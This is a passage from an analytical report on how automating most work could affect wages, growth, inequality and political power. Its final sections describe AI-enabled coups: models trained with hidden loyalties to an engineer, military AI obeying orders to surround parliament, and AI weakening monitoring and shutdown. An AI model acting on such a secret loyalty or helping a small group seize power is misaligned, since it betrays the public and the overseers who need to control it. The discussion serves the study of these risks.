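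Restrepo thinks workers as a group can't end up worse off than they would be without AI, because if they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as before and earn the old wages. He accepts that this argument fails if there are other scarce resources, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of his chapter, add that he starts from an economy with no automation, so moving from today's partial automation to full automation could still lower wages. In the past, pay has fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. This objection is serious because people living through a gradual takeoff would compare their pay with what they earned a few years earlier.

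How wages change also depends on what limits automation. If the software is ready but chips are scarce, machines take over work gradually, and in Restrepo's model total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and the software suddenly becomes good enough, pay for the affected skills drops at once. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because some tasks need far more computing power than others. If the window opened in the next few years, the chip shortage described in the previous section would probably make the gradual pattern more common in desk work.

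### Work that people want from people

Some customers' preference for human work, which may protect a few occupations, could also support pay more widely. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a weak preference of this kind could in principle keep the labour share high. In his example, the satisfaction a person gets from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work is

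10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Human work can add at most 1 to this total, while machines can add up to 10. But people get tired of machine-made goods as these become plentiful. With one unit of human work per person, labour's share of spending rises from 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person to 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten.

Trammell doesn't expect this. Beaches and minerals will stay scarce too, and may take a growing share of spending. People, companies and states also compete through things like weapons, lawsuits and advertising, where each side wants more than the other however much it already has. Some people would always want more machine-made goods, for example if these could lengthen their lives. And enjoying human work takes time, so people may stop going to concerts if something much more entertaining is available at home.

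The argument about time seems the strongest, because people can't buy more hours in the day. But even if Trammell is wrong and labour keeps a large share of income, the effect depends on machine-made goods becoming very plentiful, which may not happen before superintelligence arrives. The sector that would have to expand is also small. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, and the sector's wages amount to less than 0.6% of US output. Most of any gain might go to a few star performers.

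### How fast would the economy grow?

The case for explosive growth, like Binder's estimate, is based on the idea that machines able to build more machines can multiply much faster than people. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the reasons for expecting such growth. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, growth settles at 18% a year after full automation, compared with about 2% if AI progress continues as usual.

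The 18% figure depends on how productive machines are and how quickly they wear out. Korinek and Suh assume that machines lose 10% of their value each year. If they lost 30%, as some computer equipment might, growth would be only 8%. Binder's estimate of a doubling about once a year is much higher because he assumes that owners put nearly all output into new machines.

Automated research could speed up growth further. Korinek and Suh find that growth accelerates without limit once

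share of research automated ÷ (share of production not automated × d) > 1,

where d measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If d is 3, researchers have to do eight times as much work to keep technology improving at the same rate after it has doubled. With half of research and half of production automated, the left side is 0.33 and growth stays under control. With 90% of each, it is 3. When the two shares are equal, the threshold is 75%, which the economy would pass before the 90% point.

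Restrepo's model also automates research, but growth doesn't explode. If computing power grows 30% a year and ideas get harder to find at a comparable rate, output grows at a steady 40% a year. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions. Restrepo fixes the growth of computing power in advance, so a richer economy can't build chips any faster. Korinek and Suh allow it to build them faster, and in this part of their paper they also drop the assumption that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so no remaining human task can limit growth.

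Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has long stressed that such bottlenecks can hold back the whole economy as well as AI research. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with 2% growth, which resembles a model by Jones and two colleagues, bottlenecks keep growth from speeding up even though machines take over another 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, indefinitely.

The formula from the wage example shows how much bottlenecks would matter in a window of a few years. The table gives the growth of the whole economy if machines have already taken over the automated tasks and their output doubles every year.

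| | Desk work only (assumed to be 60% of spending), nobody moves | 90% of work, nobody moves | 90% of work, everyone has moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 43% | 82% | 98% |
| Year 2 | 27% | 69% | 96% |
| Year 3 | 16% | 53% | 92% |
| Year 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| Most that output can ever reach | 2.5 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Bottlenecks would hardly slow growth in the first few years if machines could do 90% of all work, but would quickly slow it if machines could do only desk work. An economy with very capable software but few robots could boom briefly and then grow at a fairly ordinary rate.

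These rates are too high for the start of the window, because machines would not yet have taken over most of the work. If they replaced 5% of workers in the first year, and all those people found equally useful work, output would rise by about 5% on top of normal growth. The supply of machines may also grow more slowly than the table assumes. Thompson and colleagues point out that the price of computer processors, adjusted for quality, fell 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. For a window of a year or two, growth of 5–15% a year seems more likely than explosive growth. A longer window could bring growth of 20% or more, but only if robots were no longer scarce.

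### Who would buy the output?

Even if workers lose their wages, there should mostly still be enough buyers for what the machines make in the long run, because whatever the economy produces is somebody's income. In the fivefold case above, workers have 72% less to spend, while the owners of machines receive almost five times the old national income. If the owners spend half of this and invest the rest, total consumption is about 2.8 times its old level.

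Much more spending would go to companies that sell chips, robots and electricity. Shops that sell to ordinary households would lose customers, and a supermarket chain could go bankrupt even while the economy as a whole was booming.

Demand could still fall for a while. Suppose national income is 100, and firms replace staff who earned 5 with machines that cost 1 to run. The staff used to spend nearly all of the 5. Now the owners gain 4 and perhaps spend 1, and another 1 goes to the machines' suppliers. Spending therefore falls by about 3, unless someone invests the difference. Korinek and Suh's model can't produce a slump like this, because all savings in it automatically become new capital.

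There would probably be enough investment early in the window, since Binder expects heavy spending on robots and chips. The greater danger is that the boom stops after many households have already lost income, for example because investors decide they have overbuilt. Debt would make this worse. Banks lend on the assumption that borrowers will keep earning, and a fall in wages would turn many mortgages and student loans into bad debts. Central banks could cut interest rates, but that wouldn't give displaced workers an income.

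### Owners and everyone else

Trammell and Patel (2025, *Capital in the 22nd Century*) think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. As the rich accumulated capital, workers became scarcer relative to it, so wages rose and returns fell. If AI and robots can do everything that workers do, this correction disappears, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

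The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital became equally productive, the US figure for income would rise to about 0.75.

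Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because rich and poor people own different kinds of capital. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The most valuable AI companies may stay private, which would keep small savers from investing in them. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

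About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. For others, a small amount of capital might provide a substantial income. At a 5% return, replacing a $50,000 wage takes $1 million. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, machines return 40% a year after wear and tear, so $125,000 would be enough if the owner had invested before prices rose. But 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022, and people who have just lost their wages may have to sell what they own.

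People disagree about whether inequality would then keep rising. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that everyone's place in the wealth ranking would freeze, because nobody could get rich through talent once AI founded the companies, and everyone would have equally good investment advice. Trammell and Patel think the gaps would gradually widen, because the rich would save more and have access to better investments. If two investors started with equal wealth and earned 20% and 15% a year, the first would be only 14% richer after three years, but 3.6 times as rich after thirty. During the window, what people owned at the start would therefore matter far more than differences in their returns.

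Critics have mainly attacked the assumptions. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that it is easy to lose track of the argument's separate parts, which include how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much returns differ. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says the argument works only if machines replace all labour, returns stay high, heirs keep their wealth and, as an unstated condition, humanity survives. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the newsletter writer Ben Thompson doubts that today's property laws would remain stable in a world where AI does everything. He also points out that people found new things to do after farm work declined.

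The comparison with farming is weak after the 90% point, because changing occupation would no longer help most workers. The doubt about whether property laws would hold is more serious, but it is a question about political power. If those laws did hold for the few years of the window, Trammell and Patel seem right about who would gain first.

### Countries that own little AI

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the poorest countries' large supply of underused workers, who become much more productive when foreign equipment and methods arrive. If robots can do the same work anywhere, companies have little reason to build factories where wages are low. Countries would then stay about as rich relative to one another as their starting capital made them. Some could improve their position by using their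 natural resources, as the Gulf states are trying to do by offering energy for data centres.

Using foreign AI would raise a country's output but not necessarily its residents' income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) counts only the AI and capital income that stays in the country. Suppose a country's output rises from 100 to 150, with 20% going to workers, 40% to owners of physical capital and 40% to owners of AI. If foreigners own 25% of the capital and 90% of the AI, residents keep 54% of the total, or 81. If they previously kept all 100, their income has fallen by 19%.

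It is less clear which assets such a country would need. Growiec and colleagues expect the largest share of income to eventually go to chips and robots rather than AI models, because companies can copy software almost instantly but hardware will be scarce. If so, a country with many data centres and factories that its residents owned could do well without a leading AI company. But if a few companies kept control of the best models and charged high prices for them, more of the income would go to the countries where their shareholders live.

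Workers in poor countries, like badly paid office workers elsewhere, might keep their jobs longer than workers in rich ones. But the limit on wages would be the same everywhere. If replacing a call-centre worker took $4 of computing an hour, someone earning $2 an hour could rise to at most $4, and would lose the job if the price of that computing fell below $2.

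## Would people whose work is not needed keep political power?

People who lost their wages could still vote to tax the owners of the machines. Several writers doubt that votes alone would protect them for long. They think states and companies have treated people well partly because they needed them. Their argument has four steps.

1. States need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. Companies need employees and customers.
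2. People can refuse to do these things, which gives rulers and employers a selfish reason to keep them content.
3. Once machines can do the work, and a state can live on taxes from the companies that own the machines, neither needs most people.
4. Rulers and employers then have less reason to serve them.

The fourth step concerns incentives, so it doesn't by itself show that governments would treat anyone worse, but the incentives can be strong. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education, and the child later pays $400,000 more in tax because of it. A ruler who cares only about revenue would fund that education. If machines will be doing the child's future job, the extra tax disappears, and the education depends on parents who can insist on it. The child wouldn't have paid much tax for 15 or 20 years, so a ruler who expected the window to open within that time would lose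 this motive long before most people lost their jobs.

### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if no AI system tried to seize power. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions by doing their work, since an official can bend a rule and a soldier can refuse an order. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

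The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output is paid to workers, so the economy is mainly people producing things for other people. If wages dwindle and AI systems decide what to buy and where to invest, production will follow human wants less closely. People could get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy or, in the worse version, could become unable to afford the land and energy that machines also use.

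Culture has depended on people to spread it. A belief that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems create and pass on most of what people read and watch, this limit disappears, and harmful ideas could also develop faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the erratic personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Stories about Sydney spread online and became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies now imitate it easily. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little damage.

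The state would depend less on its citizens' taxes. As machines took over policing and defence, it would also depend less on citizens' willingness to serve. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for most people to follow. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between the economy, government and public opinion. It can spread through the same connections that people might hope would let a healthy government correct a bad economy, or public opinion correct the government. Tobacco companies used their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades, and AI companies could do so with far more money. Remedies could also backfire. State support for people who have lost their wages, for example, would make them rely on the state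 just as it stops needing them.

The economic and political parts of this argument are the most convincing because they can be compared with past cases. The cultural part describes something that could happen, but Sydney is weak evidence for it.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten these organisations' hold on power. In their view, AI would remove the first reason and weaken the second. A common objection is that customers will still want people to do some jobs. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but that doesn't help if nobody has a reason to fund the school.

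The two accounts differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect the people who own or govern the AI to do well, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even these people could lose control, because anyone who insisted on making their own decisions would fall behind rivals who let AI decide. The first outcome requires much less to go wrong and could come much sooner.

### The evidence from oil

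Drago and Laine compare AI to oil, which lets a government fund itself with little work or tax from its citizens. Political scientists call a country funded this way a rentier state.

The best-known statistical test is Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and measured each country's reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP. After allowing for other influences such as income and religion, Ross found that greater reliance on oil was associated with less democracy, and not only in the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect.

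He tested three explanations:

- **The rentier effect:** governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less say.
- **The repression effect:** they can spend more on internal security.
- **The modernisation effect:** growth based on oil doesn't bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy.

Ross found at least limited support for all three. The first two could apply to AI, but the third would hardly apply within a few years, because a rich country wouldn't suddenly lose its educated population.

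In some countries, the bargain has also changed over time. According to research that Ross cites, the discovery of oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. In Jordan in the 1980s, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for representation. But John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, saw little evidence that taxes there had ever led to demands for democracy, though heavy taxes had caused revolts.

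Ross measures reliance on oil by oil exports as a share of GDP, so a country can look dependent on oil because bad government has kept the rest of its economy small. Suppose two countries each export $20 billion of oil. One has a further $130 billion of other output, so oil exports are 13% of its GDP, about the figure for Norway in 1995. The other has only $20 billion of other output, so the figure is 50%, a little above Kuwait's. If bad government kept the second economy small, the resulting correlation between oil reliance and bad government would look like an effect of oil.

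In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built much longer historical datasets and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial past, could not produce the result. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. In some tests, countries became more democratic.

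Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined that analysis and concluded that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of such wealth depends heavily on who receives it. Profits from AI go first to private companies, so a government that taxed them lightly would be more like an oil state before the 1970s. It would still need ordinary people, even though the companies no longer did.

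Latin America is another exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Dunning argues that oil money can pay for public spending, which makes the rich less afraid that voters will tax them. This would apply to AI only if the state owned a large part of it. Otherwise the rich would receive the AI profits, and paying for public spending would mean taxing them.

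On balance, oil money seems to help dictators stay in power, and *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a later review of the research by Ross, reaches the same conclusion. The evidence that oil money turns established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. So AI would probably be a greater political danger, at least at first, to people who already live under authoritarian governments than to people in democracies.

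### What Norway and the Gulf add

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

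Norway's example is encouraging for countries that already have good institutions when most labour can be automated, with two reservations. Norway did not make the first payment into its oil fund until 1996, more than 25 years after it discovered oil. And oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so Norwegians never stopped being useful to their government.

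Authoritarian rulers have used oil money in very different ways. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman built public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that rulers built welfare states where they faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion.

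People whose work a ruler doesn't need can still win substantial benefits if they pose a threat. Drago and Laine don't find this very reassuring. A ruler who gave way under threat can take the benefits back once the threat has passed, and AI surveillance might prevent the next one from forming.

The Gulf also shows that being needed isn't enough. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in several of these states, but they can't vote, and they can lose the right to stay when they lose their jobs. Citizens, many of whom have undemanding government posts, live much better. Their legal status, their family ties and the trouble they could cause protect them. So the first step of the argument is too simple as a general account of why rulers look after people, though it could still explain much of why they do so in countries that tax their workers heavily.

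### How many supporters does a ruler need?

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out a more exact account, selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every ruler needs a winning coalition, the people whose support keeps the ruler in office. Its members come from the selectorate, which is everyone with some formal say in choosing a ruler. The coalition is roughly half of the voters in a democracy, but may be a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

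A hypothetical ruler has $10 billion to spend in a country of 10 million people. If the ruler spends it on hospitals, roads and honest courts, each resident gains the equivalent of $4,000. The ruler could instead hand the money to supporters.

| Size of the coalition | Cash for each supporter | What supporters prefer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $1 million | Cash |
| 1 million | $10,000 | Cash |
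| 2.5 million | $4,000 | Either |
| 4 million | $2,500 | Public services |

The ruler of a democracy provides public services because giving cash to 4 million people would be a worse bargain. This incentive does not depend on anyone being kind or working.

The ratio of the coalition to the selectorate also affects how much supporters can demand. A dictator who needs 10,000 supporters and can choose them from 8 million people can replace any of them, so they stay loyal for a modest reward. If a ruler instead depends on five of the only six companies that can supply advanced AI, each company would probably have a place in any rival's coalition too, so it could demand a great deal. The theory therefore predicts that in a country where the ruler needs only AI companies, those companies will be very rich and citizens will be neglected.

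Voters who lose their jobs remain in the coalition, however. The coalition shrinks only if a ruler can ignore an election, which at present requires the cooperation of many officials, judges and soldiers. On this theory, the most important change between automation and superintelligence would be a fall in the number of people needed to overrule the voters. That change and mass unemployment could each happen without the other.

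### Would votes, wealth and property be enough?

Pensioners are the best existing evidence that people can keep political power without working. They do well in most rich democracies, largely because so many of them vote. But they also have allies that workers displaced by AI might lack. People who still work expect to grow old, and many have parents who would need their help if pensions fell, so a government that abandoned pensioners would alarm the taxpayers it relies on. If most people lived on government payments, few of those taxpayers would remain, though the recipients would be a majority of the electorate.

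A richer state could afford to replace the income workers lose. Suppose national income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Automation raises income to 110, but workers receive 50 and owners 60. The state could take 10 from the owners and give it to the workers, which would restore the workers' 60 and leave the owners with 50, a quarter more than before automation.

Drago and Laine object that a country which did this might fall behind others that invested everything in more AI. The strength of this pressure depends on the time available. Suppose one country's output doubles every year, while a more generous country's grows by 90%. If they start out equal, the generous country's economy will be 5% smaller than its rival's after one year, 23% smaller after five and 64% smaller after twenty. The gap would be small over a short period, but over a long one a government might come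 to see generosity as a threat to national security.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that owning shares would not protect people if their votes no longer did. He compares human owners in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Landowners began with most of the wealth and a state that served their interests, yet power passed to the people who ran the new industries. Human shareholders would be in a weaker position than the landowners because they would contribute nothing to the firms they owned, would rely on AI to manage those firms, and would need a state willing to enforce their claims.

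Owners who spend their returns do lose ground to those who reinvest, and this can happen quickly when growth is fast. If two groups start with equal wealth, and one spends all its returns while the other doubles its wealth every year, the first group's share falls from a half to 3% in five years. But owners with such high returns could easily live well while reinvesting most of their returns. The aristocracy also lost political power slowly. The House of Lords kept its veto over legislation until 1911, about 150 years after industrialisation began. Millidge's argument is a good reason to doubt that ownership would keep people in control indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to think that owners would lose control within a few years, unless someone took their property.

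### Could people still strike, vote or revolt?

Nearly all of this treats the public as passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this his main criticism of gradual disempowerment scenarios, in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and none makes people push back. He expects conflict between groups whose income depends on AI and groups that have lost their work or independence to it. The outcome would also vary by country, since the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock and China's Communist Party could restrict how firms use AI. He thinks the largest disruption might even come before the technology, because people act on what they expect.

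Jedlička is surely right that people would react, but his historical examples are mixed on whether they would succeed. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won rules on the use of AI, but the studios still needed them.

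Jedlička cites surveys from 2025 and 2026 in which the public is divided over how AI will affect jobs and how far to trust it. Most people still had work when these surveys were taken, so they are a poor guide to how people would vote without it. Some opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to corrupt the data that companies use for training. Jedlička doesn't think current protests are large enough to stop the spread of AI, but he expects them to grow, partly because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

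People have several ways of applying pressure, and these would not all fail together.

| Form of pressure | What makes it work | When it probably stops working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes in desk work | Employers lose output | Early in the window, once there are enough chips to cover for the strikers |
| Strikes in physical work | Employers lose output | When robots are plentiful, probably years later |
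| Votes | Officials and courts carry out the result | When rulers can do without their cooperation |
| Revolt | Soldiers and police refuse to stop it | When machines can do their work |

A strike can succeed after the 90% point, because an employer can only replace strikers with machines that are available now. A company with enough AI to replace a tenth of its office staff couldn't keep operating if all of them walked out, although it would probably respond by ordering more chips. Electricians and builders might have more bargaining power than ever in the first years, since the investment boom would depend on them. People who do the last tasks that machines can't do might also have more power. If surgeons still had to take responsibility for every operation, a few of them could close a hospital even if machines did the rest of the work. But these workers might use their power for themselves,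 so the other 90% of workers could not count on them.

Votes would give people power for longer, but they work slowly. In a country with an election every four years, a one-year window has a one in four chance of including an election, and a two-year window has an even chance. A new government would then need time to pass laws. Most of the useful votes would therefore have to be cast before the window opened, when people might not yet believe they were about to lose their jobs.

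The order in which these forms of pressure fail also matters, because an election result is easier to enforce if ignoring it would bring the country to a halt. If strikes and revolts had already stopped being a threat to the people in power, citizens could still vote, but they would depend entirely on those people choosing to respect the result.

This is a reason to act early, while people are still needed. They could demand a public stake in AI companies, for example, or constitutional limits on what the government may automate. But it is hard to make such a bargain last. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that elites granted the vote because the poor wouldn't believe promises of redistribution, which the rich could break once the danger of revolution was over. The vote was a better guarantee because it gave the poor lasting power. An agreement made before the window would likewise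 have to give people more than a promise of future benefits. They would need something they could still use when nobody needed their work, which might include shares in AI companies if independent courts still protected them.

### One year or several decades?

The slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would barely have begun after one year. If employers eliminated 5% of jobs, a government that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages would lose only 2.5% of its total revenue. It would still need nearly all its workers, and most of its officials and soldiers would still be people.

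Five years could change much more. Suppose total wages had fallen by 40%, through job losses or pay cuts, and the government had replaced the lost revenue by taxing companies. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. They would now have to provide about 31%, roughly the share that Norway gets from oil. The government would be closer to a rentier state, but still far from Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% of its revenue from oil. This estimate ignores revenue from sales taxes, which would also fall if people had less to spend.

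One simulation suggests that the process takes decades. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models institutions that keep dealing with the latest crisis and leave more and more decisions to AI. In the model, people lose the ability to take back control after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. This is weak evidence, because the source is a short workshop paper and the timing depends on the model's inputs. But decades would fit the slow decline of the landowners and Norway's long preparation.

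AI might speed up this loss of power, and some of it would happen before most labour could be automated, as governments and firms stopped investing in skills they no longer expected to need. Even so, if superintelligence followed one or two years after that point, a democracy with working courts would probably get through the period without its people losing power merely because their work was no longer needed. Over five to ten years, their loss of economic importance could do serious damage, especially where institutions were already weak. If a democracy collapsed within a single year, the more likely cause would be a deliberate seizure of power by people who already controlled its government, army or most capable AI.

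## Who would hold effective control during the window?

A small group could take power even in a country where nearly everyone still has a job. During the window, its chances would depend on who had effective control of the AI systems running the economy and the state. Whoever has effective control can decide what the systems do and enforce that decision despite opposition, and may not be the person legally in charge.

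Suppose a benefits ministry has replaced its 10,000 staff with AI systems that one company supplies and updates. The minister orders the systems to pay a disputed benefit. The company's owner dislikes the policy, and an overnight update makes the systems reject most claims. The minister still has legal authority, but she has effective control only if she can find out what changed and reverse it. Finding out could take months because the people who used to handle claims have left. If she cancels the contract, nobody can pay benefits next week. She can still send the police to the company's offices, which would probably settle the matter unless the police depend on the same supplier.

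Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that governments already exercise more and more of their authority through systems that private companies build. Governments remain sovereign in law, but they depend on those companies to watch, classify and sometimes coerce people.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War shows that different parties can hold the two kinds of control. Dean Ball, who drafted the US government's AI Action Plan and now works for OpenAI, described it in an interview with Mounk, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. A 2024 contract let the department use Anthropic's Claude for classified work, but not for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. The department later decided that the contract's restrictions were too onerous. Anthropic would not give up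 these two, so the department cancelled the contract and declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies such as Huawei. Punishing the company didn't give the state a version of Claude without the limits. But the state could look for another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal constrained it less than it would have if nobody else sold comparable AI.

### Why human staff are a check

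Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their decisions. These people can refuse an order, tell outsiders about it or resign. Refusal works best when it spreads, since soldiers risk less by refusing when they expect the rest of their unit to refuse too.

AI could make a plot easier to keep secret by doing work that would otherwise require more conspirators. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^100, or 13%. If AI reduces the number of people to five, the chance rises to 90%. Real conspirators choose people they trust and frighten the rest, so the individual chances are neither equal nor independent, but needing fewer people would still help them a great deal.

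An employee who resigns deprives a company of only one worker, but can also alert outsiders that something is wrong. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and some of his former colleagues publicly repeated parts of his warning. A company that had automated its research would have few people left who could give such warnings.

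Human staff are far from a reliable check on those in power. Soldiers have carried out many coups, and officials have helped to run brutal governments. Staff can also obstruct an elected government that is trying to keep its promises. In principle, AI systems could do better, because a developer could train every copy to refuse illegal orders. But anyone who controls the training could remove that refusal from every copy with one update, while a ruler who wants human officers to break the law has to win over or replace many of them.

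Machines would probably replace these workers in roughly the order in which they can replace other people.

| Staff | What could replace them | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials and analysts | Software and chips | Early in the window, or before it |
| Police | Software for surveillance, robots for arrests and crowds | Surveillance early, the rest probably years later |
| Soldiers | Software for planning and cyber operations, armed drones, robots that can hold ground | Software early, drones next, infantry last |

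A ruler could watch the whole population well before being able to arrest people without human police. Surveillance would also help the ruler find the officers most likely to refuse orders, so officers could become a weaker check on the ruler's power even before machines replaced any of them.

Armies might replace people sooner than civilian employers do, because an armed drone is simpler than a robot nurse and governments will pay more for it. A coup also doesn't require replacing everyone. In a country with 300,000 soldiers and police, replacing a twentieth of them with 15,000 machines might be enough to hold the ministries, the airport and the television stations in the capital while everyone else hesitated.

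### What each candidate commands

The leaders of AI companies decide how the models behave, who may use them and what the next update changes. They would also have the largest expert workforce in the world. At present their own staff, their boards, rival companies and the state can all stop them. But the state can't stop something it doesn't know about, and Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, complains that companies hold the key information, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Automating research would make this worse, because fewer people inside the company would understand what it was doing.

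Heads of government control the police, the budget and usually the army, and they can seize a data centre. Courts, legislatures, elections and their own officials limit what they can do. The officials would be the first of these limits to weaken, because AI systems could replace them. A president who could instruct those systems directly would be much stronger, but if the president relied on a company's engineers to instruct them, the company might become a limit in the officials' place.

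Military and police commanders have the most immediate power, because their people are armed and already in place. Their dependence on those people is the main check on them, along with rivalry between services. A general who replaced 10,000 soldiers with machines would instead depend on whoever updates the machines and could switch them off remotely.

Owners of data centres and power stations can cut off computing power and electricity, but they can't choose what the AI systems do with them. Switching off a large data centre would also stop the hospitals and payrolls that run on it, and a government could send in troops to switch it back on. The threat of a shutdown would become more powerful as machines took over more work. These sites already need few workers, so their staff have never been much of a check on the owners.

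AI systems have no legal authority, though in an automated ministry they would carry out everything the minister ordered. People can shut them down, retrain them or set other AI systems to monitor them. All of these get harder once AI systems do the monitoring and nobody remembers how to do the work without them.

In a window of a year or two, heads of government would probably hold effective control in most countries, because most of their police and soldiers would still be people and companies have no armies. This assumes governments understand what the companies are doing. In a longer window, control would move towards whoever could change the software used by the police and armed forces, which might be a president, a general or a company.

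### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials would be most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They consider AI that is better than top human experts at the skills that matter most for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. Such AI could exist well before the first superintelligence, and before robots could do most physical work.

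They describe three ways it would make coups easier. One is that institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. A president might insist that military AI systems obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable, and then order them to surround parliament. Human soldiers could refuse, but the AI systems would obey unless somebody had built in a limit that the president had been unable to remove.

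AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. An engineer or executive might train a model to secretly serve them, and the model would behave normally until it was in a position to help. A government could then buy the systems, test them and use them in its army without noticing the loyalty. If models with a hidden loyalty helped to build the next generation, they might pass it on.

The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A company's leaders might keep a system for themselves before anyone else knew it existed. OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million expert researchers, according to an estimate in an earlier section. If a few executives diverted 1% of the chips to a private project, they would have the equivalent of 200,000 experts planning cyber attacks or designing weapons. Other employees might assume the missing 1% was being used for an ordinary experiment.

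The summary of Wiblin's (2025) interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* describes three kinds of coup, in which people subvert an existing army, private groups build AI-controlled forces, or elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last seems the most likely in a short window, because a leader who already holds office needs no new weapons and each step can look legal. Building a private army would take factories and years, and it would be hard to hide.

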